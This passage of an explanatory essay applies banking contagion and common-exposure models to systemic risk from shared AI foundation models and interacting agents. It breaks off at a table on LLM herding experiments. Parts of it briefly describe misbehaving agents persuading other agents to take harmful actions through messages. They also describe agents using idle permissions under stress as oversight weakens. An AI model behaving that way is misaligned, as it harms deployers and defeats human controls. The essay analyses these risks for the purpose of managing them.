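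Their results depend on depositors being paid before other banks. Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, object that in practice banks and outsiders hold the same kinds of bank debt, so it is hard to say who would be paid first. They estimated that 50 large European banks owed, on average, about 15% of their debts to other financial institutions. If A's shortfall of 60 were instead shared among all its creditors, with other banks bearing 15% of it, those banks would at first lose only about 9 in total, and B would survive in the ring.

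### Rare failures that spread widely

Lending between real banks doesn't form a neat ring. In March 2007, a few months before the financial crisis began, Gai and Kapadia's *Contagion in Financial Networks* set out a model in which banks could be linked in almost any pattern. The model assumes that each bank spreads its interbank lending evenly over its borrowers and recovers nothing from one that fails. A bank is "vulnerable" if the failure of a single borrower is enough to make it fail too.

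Take a bank with assets of 100, of which 20 are loans to other banks, and capital of 4.5. If it has four such borrowers, it loses 5 when one of them fails, so it is vulnerable. With five it loses 4 and survives. More borrowers make the bank safer, but they also mean more links for trouble to travel along. Whether it travels far depends on the branching ratio, the average number of further vulnerable banks that each vulnerable bank exposes by failing. For this model it is

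$$R = \frac{1}{z}\sum_{j,k} j\,k\,v_j\,p_{jk}$$

where pⱼₖ is the share of banks with j borrowers and k lenders, vⱼ is the chance that a bank with j borrowers is vulnerable, and z is the average number of borrowers per bank. The j appears because a bank with many borrowers is more likely to have lent to the one that fails. When R is below 1, an outbreak dies out after a few banks. When it is above 1, one random failure can spread through a large share of the system.

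As banks add links, R first rises because there are more paths, then falls because fewer banks are vulnerable. Contagion is possible only within a middle range of links. Near the upper end of that range, almost every bank can survive one failed borrower, so an outbreak seldom starts, but one that does start reaches banks that are safe according to the formula. With ten borrowers, for example, the bank above would lose only 2 per failure and could survive two failures but not three.

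Gai and Kapadia call such a system "robust-yet-fragile". Two shocks that look identical beforehand can have very different results if only one hits a weak point. A good record therefore proves little, and in the 2010 version of their paper, Gai and Kapadia made this point about the fairly large shocks that banks had withstood before 2007. Unlike in the thousand-deployer example, the failures here can have independent causes, and the record is misleading because most of them happen to hit places where they do no harm.

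### How much the links add

All these models show how contagion could happen, and it is easy to come away thinking that it is likely. Glasserman and Young asked how much worse things are than they would be if the same banks, hit by the same losses, had no debts to one another. They found an upper limit that needs no map of the network. In a slightly simplified form,

$$\frac{\text{expected losses with links}}{\text{expected losses without links}} \;\le\; 1 + \frac{\delta}{1-\beta}$$

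Links between banks add at most δ/(1 − β) to expected losses, where δ is the highest chance that any bank fails from its own losses and β is the largest share of its debts that any bank owes to other financial institutions. The European banks in the paper's data had a β of 0.43. If no bank has more than a 1% chance of failing by itself, the links add at most 0.01/0.57, or 1.75%. This limit rises to only 4.2% if bankruptcy makes each shortfall half as large again.

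An example from the same paper shows why a failed bank often does so little damage to the others. A large bank has 150 in loans and other outside assets. It owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each of four small banks, which have capital of 5 each. The large bank has to lose more than 80, over half of those assets, before the small ones fail. Bankruptcy costs of the size just mentioned lower that threshold to 57, which is still a very large loss. Whatever caused a loss that large probably hurt the other banks directly too.

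The limit holds for losses that follow a bell curve or one of several other common patterns, even when banks' losses are correlated, but not for patterns in which extreme losses are relatively frequent. It also applies only to the average, so an extra 1.75% could come entirely from a once-in-a-thousand-years catastrophe that cost 17.5 times a normal year's losses. And δ rises in a crisis. If it were 10% instead of 1%, the links could add as much as 17.5%.

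With those reservations, it is strong evidence that unpaid debts between banks cannot explain large crises by themselves. Glasserman and Young suspect a loss of confidence instead. If lenders come to doubt a bank, the market value of its debts falls, and everyone who holds them has to record a loss even though the bank has not missed a payment. Glasserman and Young cite an estimate by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, that about two thirds of the losses from counterparties' credit problems in the 2007–09 crisis came from such markdowns and the rest from actual defaults.

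### Losing money on the same things

Banks that owe each other nothing may still have lent to the same customer. The investment fund Archegos collapsed in March 2021 and cost major banks around the world about $10 billion, according to *Risk Propagation in the European Banking System* (Valderrama and Varghese, 2026). Credit Suisse alone lost 5.5 billion Swiss francs, or 8.4% of its core capital. More often, banks share exposure to the state of the economy, which affects millions of borrowers at once.

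The usual model of this comes from the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek, and regulators use loss calculations of the same type to decide how much capital banks need. It gives every borrower a score for the year,

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,M + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon_i$$

M is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and εᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number ρ, the asset correlation, sets how much the economy matters compared with luck. A borrower defaults if its score falls below a cut-off, chosen so that the average default rate over many years is p. When a bank has thousands of borrowers, their individual luck averages out, and the share that default depends only on M:

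$$\text{share defaulting} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\,M}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

Φ(x) is the chance that a bell-curve variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the average default rate is 1%, the cut-off is −2.33. In the worst year in 1,000, M is −3.09. With an asset correlation of 0.2, the fraction in brackets is then (−2.33 + 0.45 × 3.09)/0.89, or about −1.06, so about 15% of borrowers default. With a correlation of 0.6, 54% default.

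| Asset correlation | Defaults in a typical year | Worst year in 100 | Worst year in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 0.01% | 20% | 54% |

The average is 1% in every row, and the pattern is the same as for the thousand deployers.

Asset correlation measures how closely borrowers' underlying fortunes move together, and it is much larger than the correlation between their defaults. For a 1% default rate, an asset correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a default correlation of only about 0.02, and 0.6 corresponds to about 0.18. A default correlation of 0.02 is enough to make the worst year in 1,000 fifteen times as bad as the average, but an analyst who measured how often pairs of borrowers default together might well dismiss it as noise.

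Suppose many banks hold portfolios like this one, recover half of each defaulted loan, and have capital equal to 6% of their loans. With an asset correlation of 0.2, the worst year in 100 costs each bank about 4% of its loans, and they all survive. The worst year in 1,000 costs 7%, and they all fail, even though none owes another money. Lending to thousands of borrowers doesn't prevent this, and a bank that copies its rivals' lending has its bad years at the same time as they do.

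The figures are rough. The model describes the economy with a single number, although a housing slump and an oil shock hurt different borrowers. It also holds the correlation fixed, although the correlation may rise in a crisis. And it uses a bell curve, which makes extreme values of M very rare. If extreme values are more common than that, the last column of the table is too optimistic.

### Fire sales

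Losses can also spread between banks that hold the same assets. A bank that needs cash quickly may have to sell assets at whatever price it can get, which economists call a fire sale. The sale pushes the price down, and every other bank that holds the same asset has to value its holding at the lower price. Some of them may then have to sell too. These banks are linked by the assets they hold rather than by debt, so a map of who owes what to whom would not show the link.

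Gai and Kapadia put this into their model by letting the price of banks' other assets, q, fall below its normal value of 1. A bank with j borrowers is then vulnerable if

$$\frac{K - (1-q)A^{M}}{A^{IB}} < \frac{1}{j}$$

where K is its capital, Aᴵᴮ its loans to other banks and Aᴹ everything else it owns. The bank from the earlier example had capital of 4.5, interbank loans of 20 and other assets of 80, and it was safe from a single failure if it had at least five borrowers. A fall of 2.5% in the price of its other assets costs it 2. It now needs at least eight borrowers to be safe. After a fall of 5% it needs forty, and a fall of 6% bankrupts it before any borrower has failed.

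So a small price fall can use up the capital that would have stopped contagion, and move a whole system into the range where it spreads. In the four-bank network, the fully linked banks could cover A's shortfall of 30 because each had 12 to spare. If a market fall has already cost each of them 6, the same shortfall brings them all down.

A fire sale of this kind happened in March 2020, when the pandemic reached Western economies. As Valderrama and Varghese recount from earlier research, investors rushed to withdraw money from bond funds. The funds had to sell bonds to pay them, which deepened the fall in bond prices, and central banks intervened to steady the market.

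### Which matters more?

*Risk Assessment for Banking Systems* (Elsinger, Lehar and Summer, 2006) makes the most direct comparison, using data on every bank in Austria. It simulated market and business-cycle shocks that hit all the banks' portfolios together, then traced unpaid debts through the network of interbank loans. This distinguished banks that failed because of their own losses from those that failed because another bank had not paid them. Similar portfolios were the main source of risk to the system. Contagion was rare, but it could wipe out a large part of the banking system when it occurred.

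That result fits Glasserman and Young's finding that contagion adds little on average, and Gai and Kapadia's finding that it can spread far. But it comes from one small country's banks about twenty years ago, and the answer could be different where banks owe one another more. Elsinger and colleagues also found that a central bank would need surprisingly little money to prevent contagion. In the ring of four banks, giving B the 18 it is short of would save both B and C. A loss that all the banks share costs more to repair, since each needs new capital.

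Valderrama and Varghese of the International Monetary Fund studied present-day banks using confidential supervisory data from June 2024. The 72 banks in their study hold about 90% of the euro area's bank assets. They simulated the failure of each bank in turn and traced the losses through 377 large loans and other claims between banks. Then they repeated the simulation with all the banks already weakened. In one version, each bank's five largest non-bank borrowers, such as investment funds, had defaulted. In another, market turmoil had also cut the value of banks' liquid assets by 10% and made half of their protection against bad debts, such as collateral and guarantees, worthless.

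| Conditions before a bank fails | Average loss, ten worst failures | Loss from the worst failure | Further failures, all simulations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.3% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Non-bank borrowers have defaulted | 1.5% | 3.1% | 3 |
| Non-bank defaults and market turmoil | 1.9% | 4.4% | 11 |

The losses are shares of the banking system's total capital. In normal conditions, no bank's failure caused another bank to fail. With market turmoil, seven of the simulated failures caused a total of eleven more, and none caused more than three. Even in the worst case, the system lost less than 5% of its capital.

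The losses in every row of the table spread through debts between banks, so the table doesn't compare contagion with common exposure. The rows differ in how much capital and protection the banks had when the first one failed. The table leaves out the losses that had already weakened the banks, which were larger. The non-bank defaults cut the average bank's capital by about 11%, from €16.2 billion to €14.4 billion, before any bank had failed. That is more than three times the loss from the worst failure that followed. The size of the initial shock was an assumption, chosen to be severe, so the comparison shows only that the shock in a plausible stress test can do more harm directly than through contagion.

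Valderrama and Varghese think their figures are probably too low. They left out the money that banks borrow from non-banks, which could disappear in a panic, the higher cost of replacing it, and the losses banks would suffer on their own securities as prices fell. In their model, a bank that runs out of cash sells assets at half price, but its sales don't lower the value of what other banks hold, so the model omits the main effect of a fire sale. No bank in the simulations failed for lack of cash, unlike in earlier studies and past crises. Valderrama and Varghese attribute this to the unusually large amount of spare cash that euro-area banks held at the time. Much of that cash came from central-bank support during the pandemic, and they expect the amount to shrink as that support is withdrawn.

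## Which model of bank failure fits AI deployments?

Deployers of one foundation model are more like banks that hold the same asset than banks that have lent to each other. The model is like a type of loan that many banks hold, such as mortgages, and a fault in the model is like a housing slump, which makes the mortgages go bad at every bank at once. A loan between two banks corresponds to any link through which one deployer's failure can harm another, for example when one company's agent acts on messages from another company's agent.

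Many deployers have no such links, but a fault in the model they share would still reach them all. This arrangement is known in finance as a hub-and-spoke system. Many small institutions depend on a large one at the centre and have no dealings with one another, so trouble at the hub spreads to all of them. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system. They treat hub-and-spoke as a case of common exposure as well as a kind of network. They also warn that traditional stress tests, which rely on tables of what banks owe each other, are bad at capturing a flaw in a shared AI model.

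A bank that lends $100 can lose at most $100, but a company that pays $1,000 a month for a model may let it approve millions of dollars in refunds. Even a table of what each deployer pays its AI supplier would therefore not show the size of the risk.

### A shared fault does not average out

Nagaraj and Lee turned the comparison with common exposure into a theorem. They write the harm at deployer k over some period as

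$$L_k = a_k M B + \xi_k$$

B is 1 if the shared fault occurs during the period and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that it occurs. M is the harm the fault does to a typical deployer, and the loading aₖ is how strongly it affects deployer k compared with a typical one. ξₖ is the harm from deployer k's own mistakes, which are independent of other deployers' mistakes. This harm averages μ.

Nagaraj and Lee take the average harm across all deployers and calculate its expected shortfall, the mean over the worst periods. The number τ sets how many periods count as the worst. If τ is 95%, they are the worst 5%. Provided that the loadings average 1 and p is no larger than 1 − τ, the expected shortfall approaches

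$$\frac{M\,p}{1-\tau} + \mu$$

as the number of deployers grows. The expected harm is only Mp + μ.

By the law of large numbers, the harm from deployers' own mistakes averages out to μ when there are enough deployers. Average harm then has only two possible values, μ in an ordinary period and M + μ in a period when the fault occurs. Since p is no larger than 1 − τ, all the periods with the fault are among the worst 1 − τ of periods, and make up a fraction p/(1 − τ) of those. Multiplying that fraction by M and adding μ gives the formula. The only technical step in the proof is showing that a large but finite number of deployers comes close to this limit. For this, Nagaraj and Lee use the standard result that if two quantities differ by a small amount on average, their expected shortfalls differ by at most 1/(1 − τ) times that amount.

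Suppose M is 100, p is 1%, τ is 95% and μ is 1. Expected harm is 100 × 0.01 + 1 = 2. Periods with a strike make up a fifth of the worst 5% of periods, so the expected shortfall is 100 × 0.2 + 1 = 21. The table compares this case with one in which each deployer has a separate fault of the same size and probability. It assumes that harm from deployers' own mistakes follows an exponential distribution, as in Nagaraj and Lee's simulations.

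| Number of deployers | Worst-5% average, separate faults | Worst-5% average, one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 21.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 21.0 |
| No limit | 2 | 21 |

Expected harm is 2 in every case. If the deployers' faults are separate, having a hundred deployers removes most of the risk. If the deployers share a fault, having a hundred removes only the small part of the risk that comes from their own mistakes, and adding more never brings the risk below 21. These figures are averages per deployer. With 10,000 deployers, one strike does about a million units of harm in total.

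Harm in a single period is almost never close to 21. It is about 1 in four fifths of the worst periods and about 101 in the rest. The average therefore depends heavily on how much of the tail is included. It is 11 over the worst 10% of periods and 101 over the worst 1%. Vasicek's model of bank loans has the same structure, except that the economy can be anything from slightly to extremely bad, whereas this fault either occurs or doesn't.

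Nagaraj and Lee checked the theorem by simulating up to 2,048 agents, with M at 1, p at 3% and μ at 0.15. The formula gives 0.75 and the simulation gave 0.752, both well above the expected harm of 0.18. The close match confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real AI systems, and Nagaraj and Lee say that calibrating their illustrative parameters is a largely unsolved problem.

The hardest number to estimate is p, because there may have been only one such event, or none. Suppose ten years pass without a strike. Even if p were 26% a year, there would be a 5% chance of this, so the record would be compatible with any p from almost zero to about a quarter. If the other numbers stayed the same, the expected shortfall could then be anything from 1 to 101. Nagaraj and Lee recommend assuming a range of values for p and seeing how much the answer changes, instead of estimating a single value.

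Deployers can also go wrong together when their agents run on different models. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's theorems, such agents create a common risk if they follow one another more closely under stress.

### Some deployers are more exposed than others

Two companies can use the same model and face very different risks. One might let it draft emails that an employee reads before sending, while another lets it make payments. They also write different prompts and put different limits on what the model can do. In the theorem, the loading aₖ represents all of these differences.

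If the loadings average ā instead of 1, the expected shortfall approaches

$$\bar a\,\frac{M\,p}{1-\tau} + \mu$$

With an average loading of 0.4, the worst-5% average in the example falls from 21 to 9. A fault present in every copy may also do no harm in many of them. If only 60% of deployers use the affected feature, and the fault appears at half of those, the average loading is 0.3 and the worst-5% average is 7. Adding more deployers still doesn't lower it any further.

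The formula contains only the average loading, so average harm is the same whether deployers are all alike or very unequal. But differences between deployers can greatly affect how many survive, for example if a deployer goes out of business when its harm in one period exceeds 50.

| Loadings | Harm when the fault strikes | Worst-5% average | Deployers that fail in a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 101 | 21 | All |
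| Half 0.2, half 1.8 | 21 or 181 | 21 | Half |
| All 0.4 | 41 | 9 | None |
| Half 0.2, half 0.6 | 21 or 61 | 9 | Half |

Inequality prevents half of the deployers from failing in the top two rows and causes half of them to fail in the bottom two. Someone who knew only the average could therefore overestimate or underestimate the number of failures.

*Firm heterogeneity and credit risk diversification* (Hanson, Pesaran and Schuermann, 2008) examines what happens when a bank treats unlike borrowers as identical. With expected losses held equal, ignoring differences in how close firms are to default overstates the portfolio's risk. Ignoring differences in how firms' returns move together can either overstate or understate it. A deployer's loading is more like the second kind of difference, so an analyst who assumed equal loadings might not know whether the resulting risk estimate was too high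 or too low.

An earlier version of their paper considered whether a bank can reduce its risk by choosing its borrowers more carefully. A bank with a large enough portfolio gains nothing from this if firms' exposures all come from the same distribution, but if some industries or countries are systematically different, shifting loans towards the safer ones still helps. By the same reasoning, an insurer that covered AI deployers might lower its risk by favouring industries in which people check most of what a model does.

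The simple average also gives a two-person start-up the same weight as a large bank. If ten companies account for half of all use, their loadings should get half the weight, and the mistakes specific to each of those companies won't average out as thoroughly.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Lenders to a failed bank split the loss, but every company that deploys a faulty model gets the entire fault. If twenty companies deploy the model instead of one, the first company is harmed no less. The case for a fully linked banking network depends on sharing losses, so it gives no reason to expect that more deployments would make each one safer. Glasserman and Young's limit on contagion doesn't apply either, because it concerns unpaid debts.

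Capital is another difference. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI deployers have nothing equivalent to it, because capital works only under certain conditions:

- Losses must have a common unit. In one session an agent might leak customer records, send money to the wrong account and break a regulation, and Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible rate for converting one of these harms into another.
- The buffer must cover a loss wherever it arises. A dollar of capital does, but the controls around an agent each do a different job. Hiring more reviewers doesn't make a deleted database recoverable.
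- Somebody must be able to make the loss good afterwards. No reserve can make a leaked dataset secret again.

This argument is strongest for harm that nobody can undo. It seems overstated for other kinds of harm, since courts and insurers regularly put a price on leaked records, and a company that has to compensate customers for its chatbot's mistakes pays with ordinary money. Deployers do have capital in that sense, but they lack a single number that shows whether their protection is adequate, as a capital ratio is meant to do for a bank.

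The protection deployers do have may fail when they most need it. Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the money they would lose, and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this for an agent by multiplying the chance of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning how far the harm reaches. The chance of at least one harmful action grows with each step the agent takes, so a 0.1% chance per step becomes about 9.5% over 100 steps.

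According to Nagaraj and Lee, all of these factors tend to get worse together. In their example, which uses invented numbers, an agent could normally do 0.3 units of harm, and its controls could stop or reverse 1.5. Under stress, the agent uses permissions that had been idle, which raises the possible harm to 2.2, while overstretched reviewers and weaker detection reduce what the controls can handle to 0.6. A surplus of 1.2 becomes a shortfall of 1.6 without anyone having changed the set-up. A shared fault could do this, since a team that can review fifty doubtful cases a day can't review five thousand. A bank's capital can also shrink in a crisis, but each remaining dollar still covers a dollar of loss.

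Insurance could replace some of the missing capital, but shared faults are a problem for insurers too. An insurer that covers 10,000 deployers like those in the worked example, and charges each its expected harm of 2, collects 20,000 per period. One strike costs it about 1.01 million, or roughly fifty periods of premiums. Premiums would cover the claims over a long enough time, but the insurer might run out of money before then.

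Insurers seem to have noticed the risk. The insurer AIG has proposed policy wording that would exclude AI claims. According to Tom's Hardware, AIG told regulators that it had no immediate plans to use the wording but wanted the option in case claims increased. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re expects flaws in foundation models to cause losses in many industries and countries at once. The broker warns that these losses could build up quickly and that existing methods are poorly suited to modelling them.

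A developer can roll back a faulty model, which gives AI one advantage over bank lending, where defaults can't be reversed. In the theorem, a faster repair reduces M. If a fault does 2 units of harm a day, shortening the repair from 50 days to five reduces M from 100 to 10 and the worst-5% average from 21 to 3.

That benefit depends on someone noticing the fault and on the harm being reversible. Nagaraj and Lee prove that later detection does not lower the risk of irreversible harm, which leaves prevention as the only way to reduce it.

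### When the deployers are banks

Banks use AI and also owe each other money, so both families of models apply to them. Cecchetti and colleagues sort the sources of systemic risk in finance into five groups and consider how AI could make each one worse.

| Source of risk | Example from finance | How AI could add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | Depositors can withdraw at once, but a bank's loans take years to repay | News of a flaw makes investors abandon positions they took on a model's advice |
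| Common exposure | Many banks hold mortgages | A flawed model misleads many institutions at once |
| Interconnectedness | Banks owe each other money | A few AI suppliers become hubs of the system |
| Lack of substitutes | Two networks handle most card payments | A bank cannot easily change supplier after a failure |
| Leverage | Borrowing magnifies booms and busts | Similar models react alike to the same news |

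Cecchetti and colleagues then matched eleven features of today's AI to these five sources. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems adds to all five. The small number of suppliers and the similarity of their models each add to four. The matches are the judgements of four experts and don't indicate how strong each connection is.

Their scheme also suggests how a shared fault, which begins as a common exposure, could turn into another kind of failure. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research finding that people who see a mistake lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a person. If the fault became public, many institutions might switch off the same model, or sell what they had bought based on its output, on the same day. Glasserman and Young suspected that loss of confidence does more damage in banking crises than unpaid debts do, and something similar might happen with AI deployments. Nobody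 has tested this with a real AI failure.

Leytes's artificial network of 60 AI suppliers and 220 banks joins both families of models. Leytes based its general shape on real networks, with 2,476 service links between suppliers and banks and 1,400 loans and other exposures among the banks. The average bank uses 11 suppliers, and the largest supplier serves 194 banks. A simulation lasts about a month, and each day goes as follows:

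1. A compromised supplier has a 10% chance of compromising each other supplier with which it shares a customer, and an 18% chance of recovering.
2. Banks that use a compromised supplier may become more impaired. The chance depends on how much they rely on that supplier and on AI in general.
3. A bank that is at least 40% impaired passes losses on to the banks exposed to it.
4. A bank fails if the losses it receives from other banks exceed about 94% of its capital.

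Leytes ran 150 simulations, starting from suppliers of different importance.

| Importance of first supplier | Suppliers compromised at the peak | Banks impaired at the peak | Bank failures | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| Medium | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Low | 6 | 12 | 0 | almost none |

The average loss was about 8.3 times as large for the high group as for the medium group, although the suppliers' importance scores were only about 3.1 times as high. Leytes attributes this to the top suppliers serving more of the largest banks, whose failures then harm others. If that is right, a regulator who ranked suppliers by importance would underestimate how much larger the losses from the top few are.

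But these simulations don't really compare one supplier's failure with another's, because the trouble spread from one supplier to 43 of the 60 in the high group and to about half as many in the medium group. It spread so easily because suppliers in the model can infect each other if they share a customer. Leytes acknowledges that real attackers would need something more, such as shared code or login systems. A more realistic rule would probably make both losses much smaller, and could also change the ratio between them.

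Another problem is that banks in the simulation never fail because of their own losses from bad AI, only because of losses that other banks pass on to them. Those other banks may still be able to pay their debts. If a bank has lent $10 billion to another whose operations are half impaired, it loses 10 × 0.55 × 0.5 = $2.75 billion, where 0.55 is a fixed discount that Leytes chose. In Eisenberg and Noe's model, it would lose nothing until the borrower could not pay. The simulation therefore cannot show whether common exposure or contagion matters more, because contagion causes every bank failure by design.

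Halving the number of lending links between banks cut the loss in a severe case (the 95th percentile) by 22%, and increasing the number by 50% raised the loss by 31%. Leytes warns against treating any of the figures as a forecast. The model reduces every kind of trouble to a single impairment score, so an outage, a data theft and a corrupted model all have the same effect. It therefore can't show whether misbehaviour that goes unnoticed for weeks would do more damage than a service that stops working.

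Real loss figures might not show which process matters more either. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a hidden shared fault and contagion look much the same in aggregate data, since both produce many failures close together. To tell them apart, researchers would need something closer to an experiment, such as changing which agents can contact one another and seeing whether they still fail together.

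## Can misbehaviour pass from one deployed agent to another?

Two agents can go wrong together even if they run on different models, because one may act on what the other has done. An agent that pays invoices may trust a report that another agent wrote, and a trading agent reacts to prices that other agents' trades have moved. Such links are becoming more common. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that an agent can now recruit other agents as assistants and make payments without a person's approval. The assistants it picks may be untrustworthy.

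The risk of misbehaviour passing between agents depends on the work they do. Nagaraj and Lee expect little contagion among hospital triage assistants, because they don't directly affect one another. They expect more among programming agents that share code and passwords, since a fault in one agent can reach the others through these.

### When does an outbreak take off?

Suppose each agent has links to c others on average, chosen at random, and a failure passes along any one link with probability q. The branching ratio is then β = cq. With eight links per agent and a 10% chance of transmission along each, β is 0.8. One failure causes 0.8 more on average, those cause 0.64, and so on. The total, including the first, averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, whether the network has ten thousand or ten million.

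Above 1, each round of failures is larger than the last until the outbreak starts to run out of unaffected agents. The share S of the network that it finally reaches solves

$$S = 1 - e^{-\beta S}$$

An agent escapes only if no link carries misbehaviour to it from an affected agent. The average number of such links per agent is βS, so in a large random network the chance of having none is e^(−βS). This chance must equal the share of agents that escape, so 1 − S = e^(−βS). S = 0 always solves this equation, and it is the only solution when β is 1 or less.

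| Branching ratio | Share a large outbreak reaches | Average share reached per initial failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | none | none |
| 1.2 | 31% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% |

The last column is lower because many failures die out before they become large outbreaks. In this model, the chance that a single failure starts a large outbreak is also S. At a branching ratio of 1.2, about 69% of failures die out early, and there is a 15% chance that five in a row will do so. A company that has seen five incidents die out therefore can't be sure that its agents are below the threshold.

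Nagaraj and Lee simulated networks of 4,000 agents, and above the threshold the results differed from the formula by half a percentage point on average. However, nobody has a good estimate of the branching ratio in real deployments. The random links are also a simplification. If a few agents deal with almost everyone, misbehaviour tends to reach them early and spread widely from there, so the branching ratio is higher than the average number of links suggests. The threshold would still exist, but an operator who multiplied c by q could wrongly conclude that the network was below it.

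### Dividing the network into blocks

An operator can limit an outbreak by dividing the agents into m blocks of equal size, with no links between blocks. An outbreak that starts in one block can't leave it, so it reaches at most S/m of all the agents, where S is the share it would reach in an undivided network. With a branching ratio of 2, the limit falls from 80% of the network to 40% with two blocks, 20% with four and 5% with sixteen. The outbreak still reaches about 80% of the agents in the affected block.

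This calculation assumes that each agent keeps as many links as before, all of them now inside its own block. If the operator cuts the links that cross a boundary without replacing them, the benefit is larger. In a random split into two blocks, each agent loses about half its links, which reduces the branching ratio from 2 to 1 and prevents large outbreaks. But the agents can no longer do work that depended on those links.

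The limit of S/m also holds only if misbehaviour starts in a single block. If it starts in three of the sixteen blocks, it can reach 15% of the agents, and if it starts in all sixteen, the limit is 80% again. Nagaraj and Lee raise this problem for deliberate attacks, which could strike several blocks at once. A fault in a shared model would do the same without an attacker, because every block would contain faulty agents from the start.

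Even a branching ratio below 1 gives less protection if trouble starts in many places. Suppose a fault appears in a share g of the agents at once and then spreads. The equation for the total share becomes

$$S = 1 - (1-g)\,e^{-\beta S}$$

Nagaraj and Lee use this equation for agents that make one another more likely to cause harm, but it applies to any problem that spreads along random links. When β is 0.8, a fault that starts in 1% of agents reaches about 4.5% of them, and one that starts in 10% reaches 28%. So even if an operator has shown that no single failure can spread far, a shock that hits many agents at once could still spread beyond them.

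### Links that carry requests

Separating agents' passwords and tools doesn't fully separate the agents if they can still send one another messages. An agent that has gone wrong may ask another to do something harmful and make the request look legitimate. If the second agent agrees, it acts with its own permissions, and no security barrier has failed. Nagaraj and Lee treat this as a second network on top of the technical one. If each agent can send messages to c′ others on average, and a recipient goes along with a harmful request with probability p, the combined branching ratio is

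$$\beta = cq + c'p$$

A technical team might measure cq at 0.8 and report that the network is safe. But requests can add to that figure, and the two networks together can have a large outbreak even when neither would have one by itself. If requests contribute 0.4, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the agents. If they contribute 0.8, the total is 1.6, and it can reach 64%.

Dividing the network also has to cover both kinds of link. If requests alone have a branching ratio of 1.2, a large outbreak reaches at least 31% of the agents, no matter how many blocks the technical team creates. According to Nagaraj and Lee, nobody currently divides the network of who may message whom.

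The two numbers can be added only if an agent that has agreed to a harmful request then spreads trouble in both ways. If it can only pass on the request, the spread is dangerous only when one of the numbers exceeds 1 by itself, so 0.8 and 0.4 together are safe. Nagaraj and Lee assume that agents spread trouble in both ways, and think this usually holds in a shared workspace, where the harmful action is often to write something that other agents then read. The sum is the more cautious figure for an operator to use.

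### Agents that copy one another

Agents may also adjust to what the others are doing without anyone asking them to. Suppose each agent adds to its own harm a fraction λ of the average harm it sees among the others. Nagaraj and Lee prove that the average harm is then exactly

$$\frac{\text{average harm without copying}}{1-\lambda}$$

The multiplier comes from repeated copying. If a shock makes every agent do 10 units of harm and λ is 0.5, each agent adds 5 units in response, then 2.5 in response to that, and so on, up to a total of 20 each. If λ is 0.9, the total is 100. Economists call 1/(1 − λ) the social multiplier. In the earlier example of a shared fault, a λ of 0.5 doubles expected harm from 2 to 4 and the worst-5% average from 21 to 42.

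Copying of this kind only multiplies a shared risk that already exists. If the deployers in that example had no shared fault and made only independent mistakes, copying would raise average harm from 1 to 2. But the independent mistakes would average out, so harm would be close to 2 in every period and no period would be especially bad. Anyone who calls communication between agents a systemic risk should therefore identify the shared risk it amplifies.

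Nagaraj and Lee describe one way misbehaviour could spread between agents without a shared model or a shared fault. Agents might copy one another more under stress, for example when they have less time or weaker evidence of their own. In their illustration, each unit of harm leads to an average of λ further units through copying, where λ is normally 0.1 but rises to 0.6 in the 3% of periods when conditions are bad. If the harm from agents' own mistakes averages 1, total harm averages 1/(1 − λ), which is about 1.1 in a normal period and 2.5 in a bad one. Neither adding agents nor running each on a different model narrows that gap.

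The theorem is sound, but its main assumption, that agents defer to their peers more under stress, is a conjecture, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. No experiment has tested it. They suggest repeating existing copying experiments with shorter deadlines, conflicting information or a higher penalty for being wrong alone. If λ did not rise under stress, copying would only multiply risks that agents share for other reasons.

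The result is less surprising given that these agents, though they share no model, share an environment that makes them all more deferential at the same time, which is close to a common shock. The effect is also fairly mild with these numbers. A bad period causes 2.25 times as much harm as a normal one, compared with 101 times for the shared fault in the earlier example. To reach a 101-fold increase by copying alone, agents would have to pass on about 99% of what they saw.

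Dividing agents into groups that face stress at different times would reduce the risk of extreme harm, but the benefit would grow slowly as groups were added. In the simulations, the gap between average harm in the worst 5% of cases and expected harm fell by about four fifths with 16 groups and nine tenths with 64. A market-wide panic would hit every group at once, so dividing the agents might not help when it was most needed.

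### Do language models follow the crowd?

Hansen and Lee (2025) studied copying among AI agents in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They used a trading game that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had designed for 32 finance professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Traders buy or sell one at a time, and the price adjusts after each turn. Each trader sees the earlier trades and receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time. A trader who ignores the hint and does what most of the others have done is herding.

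Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro played the game. In its simplest version, herding never pays, because the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed. The AI agents followed their hints in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. The professionals traded the same way whatever the hint in 19% of decisions. The agents did this in 9%, always trading against the crowd.

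In the next version of the game, the price responds more slowly to trades, so following the crowd can be profitable. Hansen and Lee also ran this version with extra instructions. The table uses figures from their 2026 presentation of the work, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*.

| | Professionals | AI agents | AI agents told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
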